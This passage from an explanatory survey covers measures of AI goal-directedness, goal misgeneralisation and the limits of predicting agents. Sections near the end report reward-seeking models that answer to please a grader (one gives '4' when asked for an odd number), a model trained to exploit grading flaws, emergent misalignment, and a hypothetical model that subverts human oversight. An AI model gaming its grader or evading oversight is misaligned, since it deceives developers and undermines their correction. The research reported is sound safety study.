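Alice's call is ambiguous because we know neither what she wants nor what she believes about Bob's cards. McGregor and colleagues study this ambiguity in general. In their account, an observer attributes beliefs and a goal together by imagining an environment that sometimes produces a success. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would have a higher chance than the system's own of succeeding at least once in that environment. The imagined environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

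In one of their examples, a robot succeeds on its first step nine times in ten and enters room X. Otherwise it fails and enters room Y. In X, pressing a red button brings another success, while in Y only a green button does. The robot can't tell which room it is in or whether it has succeeded, and it always presses the green button.

Green is the right choice if the robot wants to succeed at least once, because it makes one success certain, whereas always pressing red would leave one run in ten without any. It looks foolish if the robot wants its next press to succeed, because red would work nine times in ten. When the robot is about to press green, we can say either that it is certain it is in Y, or that it thinks it is probably in X but believes there is nothing left to win there. Both attributions make green the best choice, and McGregor and colleagues prove that both kinds can be updated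 consistently as the robot receives new information.

They also prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. If the system's behaviour involves no chance, there is one for which its policy is the only optimal one, since we can attribute to it the belief that any other action would make success impossible. A random policy can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of non-random policies that would do just as well, unless the system's abilities are limited. For example, a driver who needs the second exit but can't remember whether they have passed the first will never get there by always turning off or always driving on. Tossing a coin at each exit gets them there a quarter of the time.

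Biehl and Virgo's definition is stricter because it also requires the machine's internal states to fit the attribution, but more than one combination of goal and beliefs may still satisfy it. Neither test measures how useful an attribution is. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that theirs omits Dennett's point that the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others.

### Dogs and chatbots

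We can usually work out what an animal believes because we have a good idea of what it wants. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us guess the third. They suggest that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's drives in most situations. If a hungry dog ignores the cupboard and sniffs under the table, we can infer that it thinks the food is under the table.

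We are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. One candidate goal is to reduce the error that its training penalised. Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, which may be true in a sense but isn't something we expect animals to think about.

Suppose a model tells one user that a product is safe and another that it is dangerous. It may believe the product is dangerous and want to mislead the first user. It may have answered both honestly, if something in the first conversation changed what it believed. Or it may have taken the first user's prompt as an invitation to play a salesperson.

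Amin and Singh could tell explanations apart by moving walls because they assumed the agent's reward stayed the same. An experimenter can change a model's prompt even more easily, but the new prompt may change the model's beliefs, or start or end a role-play. If the model's answer changes, the experimenter may not know which of these caused it.

Conversation also provides little independent evidence of what a model believes. We might catch a person doing something that contradicts what they have told us, but a chatbot can only make more statements, and if two of them conflict, it isn't obvious which one it believes. Smith and colleagues think agents that write and run code may be easier to interpret, because their actions can contradict their statements. Programmers already infer beliefs from what coding assistants do. For example, they may decide that an assistant is failing because it is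 mistaken about which packaging tool a project uses, and correct the prompt. To infer this, they have to assume that the assistant is trying to do what they asked.

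## Measuring how well an objective predicts a policy

When many objectives fit a policy, an observer can still work out how much each one helps to predict it. For instance, attributing a desire to stay put to Dennett's lectern adds nothing to what we could already predict about it. Researchers have proposed several measures, most of which compare predictions based on the objective with those based on an alternative, such as random guessing or a fixed habit.

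### Scoring the mouse

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. To use it, an observer needs a utility function to test, the system's policy or records of its behaviour, and a way to find out how well other policies would perform in the same environment. For example, a mouse's policy might be to head towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

The observer first works out which levels of expected utility a policy could attain. If a mouse gets +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, its expected utility can be anything from −1 to +1.

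For each of these levels, the observer builds the policy that attains it with the highest *entropy*, a measure of randomness that is greatest when every action is equally likely. Our mouse averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The most random policy with that average finds the cheese 80% of the time on both sides. A mouse could also average 0.6 by always finding cheese on the right and finding it only 60% of the time on the left, but wanting cheese is no reason to do better on one side. Choosing the most random policy avoids adding assumptions that don't follow from the utility function. These policies are the soft-optimal ones, with a different β for each level of utility.

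The observer then takes the log of the probability that each of these policies gives to each of the real mouse's moves, and averages the logs for each policy. The policy with the highest average predicts the mouse best. Finally, the observer subtracts the average for random guessing, which is log(1/2), or −0.69, from that highest average.

| β | Predicted chance of going towards the cheese | Average log probability | After subtracting random guessing |
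|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.70 | −0.53 | 0.17 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1.10 | 0.90 | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| 2.30 | 0.99 | −0.93 | −0.24 |

The best prediction comes from β = log 2, or 0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, because a policy with unlimited β predicts every move with certainty and log(1) is 0. In larger problems, a computer searches for the best β by raising it if the real system earns more utility than the model policy and lowering it if the real system earns less, until the two earn the same.

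The score is also how much evidence one trip provides, on average, that the mouse is pursuing the goal rather than moving at random. If the mouse finds the cheese on 16 trips out of 20, that record is about 47 times as likely from a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time as from one that moves at random. A record of 20 out of 20 is about a million times as likely from a mouse that always succeeds as from one that moves at random.

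A mouse that always goes right finds the cheese half the time and scores 0. If the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score 0.69, the maximum, because the calculation covers only situations that arise in the chosen environment. The lopsided mouse, which makes all its mistakes on the left, scores 0.19 just like the steady one, because the score depends on a policy only through the utility it achieves. An observer can therefore use the score to calculate how often the mouse will go wrong, but not on which side.

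### Rescaling, limits and cheese-haters

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utilities by any nonzero number, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged, because the best β adjusts to the new scale. If β were fixed at 1, the score would depend on the scale of the utilities. Doubling them would then improve the average log probability for a perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018 without any change in the mouse.

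The score is never negative, because random guessing is always one of the policies the observer can choose. Its maximum is the natural log of the number of options at each decision, summed over all decisions. This maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two moves and 6.9 for ten such choices. A policy reaches it if it is the only optimal one. Longer tasks can score higher, so scores from problems of different sizes are not directly comparable.

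A third result is that a system always scores 0 for a utility it cannot affect. If the mouse's moves make no difference to whether it rains, every policy earns the same utility from rain, and the most random of these policies is random guessing.

A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. The observer builds policies for every attainable level of utility, including levels below what random movement would achieve, and the best prediction for this mouse comes from β = −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the system performed as it did by accident, and avoiding the cheese this often by accident is as unlikely as finding it this often. They note that anyone who prefers can make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. An observer should report the sign of β along with the score, because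 the sign shows whether the mouse tends to find or avoid the cheese.

If we don't know which utility function to test, we can calculate the score for many and take the highest. We still have to choose which features of the world the utility may depend on. If it depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, then because rescaling doesn't matter, there are three cases: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to miss it, or is indifferent.

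According to one theorem, a system that can affect next week's events only through the state of the world tomorrow is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state, under some utility function, as towards next week's events. An observer therefore doesn't have to look as far ahead as next week, because a plan for next week should be detectable in what the system does to the world by tomorrow.

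### When the nearest goal wins

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff squares between them. Wind blows it one square further up with probability 0.3. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated an optimal policy for each version. They then scored each policy twice, first with the reward it was optimal for, then with the best-fitting utility function they could find using a small neural network.

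| Squares in the goal | Score with the actual reward | Score with the fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four policies are optimal, but three of them score much lower with their actual reward than the first does. Many policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. The fitted utility scores higher with the larger goals because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better. (With one square, the fitted score is the lower of the two. The search is not guaranteed to find the best utility function.)

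An observer who inferred the agent's objective by choosing the one with the highest score would conclude that the agent wanted the nearest squares. The observer could then predict the agent's route in this grid well, but would have no reason to expect the agent to go to the other goal squares if someone blocked the nearest ones.

In another experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. As the proportion of random actions rose from 10% to 50%, the score with the environment's reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the fitted score fell from 26.1 to 2.9.

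### Agent or device?

Random guessing is a weak rival. A robot that runs in circles is easy to predict without any goal, and a more demanding test would compare the goal with a simple habit. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this with Bayes' rule. They describe a *device* by a rule that links inputs directly to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes, following the epsilon-greedy rule. The observer starts by giving the two kinds of explanation equal probability. Then

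P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

Each term on the right is an average. For agents, the observer averages over all candidate goals and all possible error rates, and for devices, over all rules that might link inputs to outputs.

We can try their formulas on ten trips by the mouse. Suppose cheese is the only candidate goal, and a device's move can depend only on which side the cheese is on.

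| Ten trips | Probability from an agent | Probability from a device | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese always on the right, mouse always goes right | 1/11 | 1/11 | Even |
| Cheese on each side five times, mouse always finds it | 1/11 | 1/36 | 3.3 to 1 for an agent |
| Cheese on each side five times, mouse always goes right | 1/2,772 | 1/36 | 77 to 1 for a device |

In the first row, the observer has seen only one kind of situation, and the two explanations tie. In the second, the agent explanation does better because the observer has to learn only how often the mouse makes mistakes, while the device explanation has a separate unknown to learn for each side. This advantage grows with the variety of situations in which one goal works.

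Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the candidate goals. A device's move could depend on its last move and on what was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules even without mistakes. The table gives the negative log of the probability each explanation assigns to the moves, so a lower number means a better prediction.

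| Behaviour | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference is 6.9, which makes the agent explanation about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. The clumsy triangle also counts as an agent, because its balloon was so hard to reach that a simple rule would be unlikely to get there. Neither explanation predicts random movement well, but the device explanation predicts it slightly better and has a probability of 92%.

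The result can depend on what kinds of agent the observer allows. One triangle set off towards a balloon and then turned towards a different one. It scored 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent with a single fixed goal, where lower scores mean a better fit, so it looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, its score as an agent fell to 30.3.

The test also depends on how the observer describes devices. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" is about as short as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The part of AlphaGo, a Go program, that proposes moves also responds directly to the board, but describing its rule takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is brief. If any computer program can be a device, some devices plan towards a goal, and describing an agent as a device adds only a fixed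 amount to the length of the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this equivalence.

### Drawing goals at random

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't test for a particular goal. They calculate how much more often a policy turns up when someone draws a random reward function and finds a near-optimal policy for it than when someone simply draws a random policy:

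goal-directedness = P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | random policy)

Even in the simple case of the mouse, the ratio depends on what we allow a goal to be about. The mouse has four policies that involve no chance: finding the cheese, avoiding it, always going left and always going right. A random draw picks each with probability 1/4. If the random reward depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, half of all rewards lead to finding it and half to avoiding it, so those two policies have a ratio of 2 and the other two have a ratio of 0. If we instead draw a separate reward for each combination of move and cheese position, all four policies are equally likely and have a ratio of 1.

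In larger problems, nobody can list all the rewards, so Xu and Rivera generate examples of both kinds of policy in equal numbers and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from a random reward, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They can make the test stricter by drawing *sparse* rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, because an agent may have to plan many steps ahead to reach a nonzero reward.

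The experiments used 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy made the agent stay where it was, followed by how many other states the agent could reach from the places it visited. Policies made for a reward tended to keep the agent moving and able to reach many states. The classifiers could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary ones. In environments where actions had random effects, policies for random rewards were spread almost as evenly as random policies, so classifiers had little to tell them apart by.

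For language models, Xu and Rivera varied how many tokens the model learned from, instead of how sparse the rewards were. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, using the errors on one random token per text, on ten, or on all of them. A classifier using the models' internal activity ranked the three groups in the right order, even for models trained on a different set of problems. This shows that the training method leaves a detectable trace, but it is much weaker evidence about goals. A model trained on one token per text is still learning to predict text, and nobody has shown that it plans further ahead.

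### Ability and effort

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may have a poor sense of smell or may not be trying very hard. The measures so far don't separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

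If the mouse's sense of smell lets it reach the cheese at most 80% of the time, and it does so, it scores 1 on this measure. If it can smell the cheese perfectly but still reaches it only 80% of the time, it scores 0.6. A mouse that can smell the cheese perfectly and avoids it 80% of the time scores −0.6. A score above 1 would mean that the observer had underestimated the mouse's abilities.

Everitt and colleagues test what a model is able to do by splitting a task into parts and testing each part alone. Their tasks involve three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the first task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings have a standard deviation of 10% of the true height. If two blocks are 9 and 10 cm tall, a model that measures each once will get them in the wrong order 23% of the time.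 With ten measurements of each, it will do so about 1% of the time.

The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. In an example with four blocks, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If the simulated builder averaged 16.8 cm and the model averaged 16.2 cm, the model's score would be its gain over random choice divided by the simulated builder's gain, which is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

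In the second task, the model is given the blocks' heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible, which takes reasoning but no measuring. In the third, it also has to build the towers, while the environment replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupts with a passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combines the other three.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. No model clearly made full use of its abilities in the first and fourth tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models usually fell short because they measured too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini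 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes in the third task but still scored very high, because they did about as well as their performance on the separate parts predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at following a building plan by itself, but no better than the others at the full task, so they scored lower.

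Predictions based on these models' goal and abilities would have been too high. The shortfall was fairly regular, however, with the models ranking in roughly the same order on all four tasks and in a similar order on their willingness to rebuild a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

A low score may have causes other than a lack of effort. The models might have lost track in a long conversation. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps within one conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length is unlikely to explain most of the gap. A model might also fail to see how the parts fit together, though the transcripts suggest that the models nearly always understood this. A competing aim is the hardest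 explanation to exclude. Developers often train models to be brief and to finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be serving that aim well.

### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern cases that a definition might get wrong. If there is no cheese in a maze, every way of moving is equally good at finding it, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. A definition that counted all optimal behaviour as goal-directed would therefore count this mouse as pursuing cheese. It would also count a stone as goal-directed, because lying still is the best a stone can do.

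MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 in both cases, since neither the mouse nor the stone can affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so by this measure all behaviour in the empty maze is equally goal-directed. This is a fair warning about how to read a zero, since a mouse searching desperately for cheese would score the same as one asleep in a corner. But MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence is not necessarily a lack of goal-directedness. An observer can look for more evidence by putting cheese in the maze.

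In a third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes. As long as both moves have the same utility, the most random policy is random guessing, and the score is 0 however we draw the causal diagram. The score therefore doesn't depend on whether we say that the mouse's move "affects" its utility, though Rajcic and Søgaard think it does. But Everitt and colleagues' formula fails here, because the best result equals the random one and the formula divides zero by zero.

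The objection about *granularity*, or how finely we specify a goal, is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, any food, or cheese now but not later. We can score each version separately, and we can distinguish some of them by offering the mouse an olive or delaying the meal. But versions that predict the same behaviour in every situation tested get the same score. In CliffWorld, the narrower version scored higher than the reward for which the policy was optimal.

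The observer has to choose which features utility can depend on before calculating the score, and making the description as fine as possible doesn't help. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if utility can depend on a system's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because we can always say that the system wanted to do exactly what it did. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. But if the observer leaves out the feature that a system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

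In Rajcic and Søgaard's last example, two mice can each smell the cheese and see what the other decides. If they move at the same time, each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop that the standard calculation cannot handle. Letting each mouse see only the other's *previous* move would remove the loop. If the second mouse also follows a fixed policy, the observer can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment and calculate the score as usual.

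This no longer works if the second mouse adapts. When the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has lost the scent, and the first may have anticipated that. Methods from game theory can handle such reasoning in small cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. None of the measures here can practically be applied to many agents that keep adjusting to one another.

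Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that it has no recognisable signature. But raw weights are unusually hard to compare, because two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order. The result is therefore little evidence against methods that read a network's activity while it runs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines such methods with grid-world tests because behaviour alone leaves too much undetermined.

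### Relative to what?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these problems that a goal-directedness score describes how well a particular model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They argue that before we can say whether a thermostat is an agent, we must decide where it ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as causes, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

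Orseau and colleagues accept much of this when they call their result a subjective probability, as do MacDermott and colleagues when they warn that theirs is "highly dependent" on the choice of variables. But a quantity can be relative without being arbitrary. A train passenger's speed can be zero relative to the train and 100 miles an hour relative to the track, and both figures are correct. Similarly, two observers who agree on the environment, the features that matter and the utilities to test will calculate the same score for the same policy. Whether a goal predicts that policy better than guessing is then a matter of fact, and an observer needs that fact for prediction. The objection does count against ranking systems by a single number when the observers made these choices differently for each system.

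Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using the measures as practical tools in suitable settings, provided that researchers state their assumptions. For safety, they prefer to run AI agents together in realistic simulations and watch for harmful patterns, without first attributing objectives to them. They admit that people may later use the agents in ways that the simulations didn't cover.

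## Predicting behaviour in new environments

An objective may fit all of a system's observed behaviour and still lead to wrong predictions in a new environment. A *distribution shift* occurs when people use a system in situations that differ from those in which they trained or observed it. After a shift, two objectives that used to imply the same actions may imply different ones. Behaviour can also be hard to predict even when the observer has the right objective, because the observer may not know what the system believes about the new situation.

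### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the video game Ward and colleagues used in their test for intention, a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so reaching the coin and going right required the same actions in every level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, as in Ward and colleagues' test.

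In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. An agent that simply gets stuck shows a failure of capability instead. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues use Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. They count a low reward as goal misgeneralisation only if some goal predicts the behaviour better than a fixed rule does. When they tried this on artificial routes through a grid, routes that led straight to where the target used to be had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, compared with 7% for routes that wandered at random until they met a memorised path.

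The designers' reward was correct in these experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this problem from goal misspecification, in which the goal people give a system is a poor proxy for what they want. In one experiment it cites, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but did not make the answers right more often.

A few exceptions during training can prevent goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues' agent did much better when the coin was in a random place in 2% of training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collected coins elsewhere. But training needed more variety in mazes with cheese near the top right corner, where the agent kept using location as a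 guide until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

### Several wrong goals

If the agent isn't pursuing the coin, its goal might be to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. The network that Langosco and colleagues trained has one part that chooses actions and another, the *critic*, that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. An observer who had inferred the goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop.

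Sometimes the training doesn't favour either candidate objective. In one maze experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this counts as misgeneralisation depends on whether the designers wanted yellow things or lines.

In another experiment, the agent needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening a chest. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It was now pursuing keys as a goal, although they had only been a means to the reward and half of them were useless.

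The stakes in these games are low, but Google DeepMind (2022) describes two imaginary models that behave identically throughout training but have different goals. One of them would try to subvert human oversight to carry out its plans. We couldn't tell which model we had from its behaviour in training alone.

### How rare can the exceptions be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows when ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 of 100 training mazes, and a mouse gets 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, and one that always goes to the cheese averages 1. If training accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best, it could produce either mouse. In new mazes where the cheese is never in the corner or on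 the way there, the mouse that goes to the corner averages 0.

The general theorem is that if the share of training levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, then a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly in the new environment can still meet the training standard. This doesn't mean that training will produce such a policy, but in the researchers' experiments it often did. Agents misgeneralised until about 10% of training levels separated the corner from the cheese. In mazes where the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this, so the safe percentage evidently varies with the environment.

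Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on the levels where its *regret*, the gap between its result and the best possible one, is largest. The corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of only 0.01, but its regret is 1 in the maze where the cheese is away from the corner. A second program searches for mazes like this and trains the agent on them. If the agent then comes within some small distance of the best result in every level, it must also come within that distance in any new mixture of those levels.

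In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels separated the goals. But the second program has to estimate the best possible result in each level. When its estimates were poor in the keys and chests task, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training. The remedy also requires designers to create the exceptional levels and reward the right thing in them.

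### Predicting from the training history

An observer who can't watch an agent in a new environment may still know how it was trained. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated how much this helps to predict the agent's behaviour. They trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze, and then trained many of them again on a different object. They then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

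Training did not require an agent's choices between these pairs to be consistent, but they mostly were. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and applied the soft-optimal rule, with the scores as expected utilities and β set to 1. For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the rule predicts that it will choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. So an agent's choices in some new mazes are a good guide to its choices in others.

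Brown and Young make predictions from the training history alone by simulating how training changes what the agent values. Each feature, such as red or cross-shaped, has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises these values until their sum reaches a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 4, every value starts at 0, and the agent learns all features equally easily.

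| | Red | Cross | Ring | Total for a red cross | Total for a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After further training on a red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

In this simplified version, the agent ends up preferring the red cross, even though its latest training rewarded only the red ring. The ring shape is worth only 1, because red was already valuable and left less for the shape to gain. It would have been worth 2 if the agent had trained only on red rings. In the real agents, too, features of the first object kept their value after the second stage, and a feature that both objects shared kept new features from becoming as valuable as they otherwise would have.

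The full version allows for some features being easier to learn than others and for the agent confusing some features. It uses 57 numbers to predict the choices of all 298 agents, each a network with 4.8 million parameters. It predicted better than a version that used only the latest training object. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also worked on agents trained in two. Ignoring the order of the stages made the predictions only slightly worse.

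Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. A rule such as "shape matters more" may therefore not carry over from one experiment to another. Brown and Young tested only one kind of network, in mazes, with at most two stages of training, whereas developers usually train language models in more stages.

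### Pleasing the grader

Language models can misgeneralise too. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralisation to *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow task, such as giving harmful advice, makes a model behave badly across a much wider range of situations.

A closer counterpart to the coin and the wall comes from the grader that scores a model's answers during training. What the grader rewards is usually also what the developers want, so a model may learn to pursue either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data shows a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

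To separate the two goals more systematically, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The other learned the reverse. They then calculated

grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always did what it thought the grader wanted, −100 for one that always sided with the leadership, and 0 for one that ignored both.

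Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at several points in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow during the run. Late in the run, the model's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they measured the gap in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. The gap averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

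An observer who saw the late o3 model behave honestly in a test might conclude that it was trying to be honest. This conclusion would predict the model's behaviour as long as it believed that graders rewarded honesty, but might fail if that belief changed. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) suggests looking for such problems by using several proxies for what the developers want and keeping some out of training to use as tests. It adds that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between a proxy and the true objective, so the choice of proxy matters more as models improve.

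### Two treatments and a second drug

In all these cases, the observer's problem was that they did not know the objective. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) begins instead with an observer who knows exactly what an AI is trying to maximise, and knows that it always takes the action it expects to work best.

Bellot and colleagues represent the AI's behaviour as if it formed its expectations using a *world model*, a set of causal mechanisms that determine each variable from other variables and hidden factors. They make no claim about the AI's inner workings. They assume that the AI is *grounded*, which means that its beliefs about the effects of every decision in its training environment are exactly right. The observer has seen enough of each decision to know these effects too, and can therefore predict what the AI will do in that environment.

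In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, so that as many patients as possible recover. Blood pressure, which is also either 0 or 1, affects recovery too. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is.

| Type | Blood pressure in training | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
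| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4. But nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is 1, and the AI's world model could fill this gap in more than one way.

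| Type | Model A, treatment 0 | Model A, treatment 1 | Model B, treatment 0 | Model B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recovery rate | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit every observation from training. With model A, the AI will keep prescribing treatment 1, and with model B it will switch to treatment 0. If model A is true of the real patients but the AI has model B, 20% of them will recover when 80% could have. Yet the AI is pursuing the objective its designers intended, and it was right about the effects of both treatments in training.

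This difficulty is familiar in the study of cause and effect. Knowing how patients with a certain blood pressure tend to fare doesn't tell us what would happen if a drug gave everyone that blood pressure. According to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, described in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), observations alone leave the effects of interventions undetermined for almost all causal models.

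### Ruling out a decision

An observer who can't work out an AI's world model may still be able to rule out some of its decisions. Bellot and colleagues call an AI *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. When the AI has only two treatments to choose from, ruling out one makes it both weakly and strongly predictable.

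To rule out treatment 0, the observer has to show that treatment 1 looks better in every world model that fits the observations. The *preference gap* is the expected utility of one decision under the AI's model, minus that of another. We can find its lowest possible value by supposing that every patient whose response we haven't seen would fail to recover under treatment 1 and would recover under treatment 0.

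The first theorem turns this into a test. When the AI has no other information about each case, the observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

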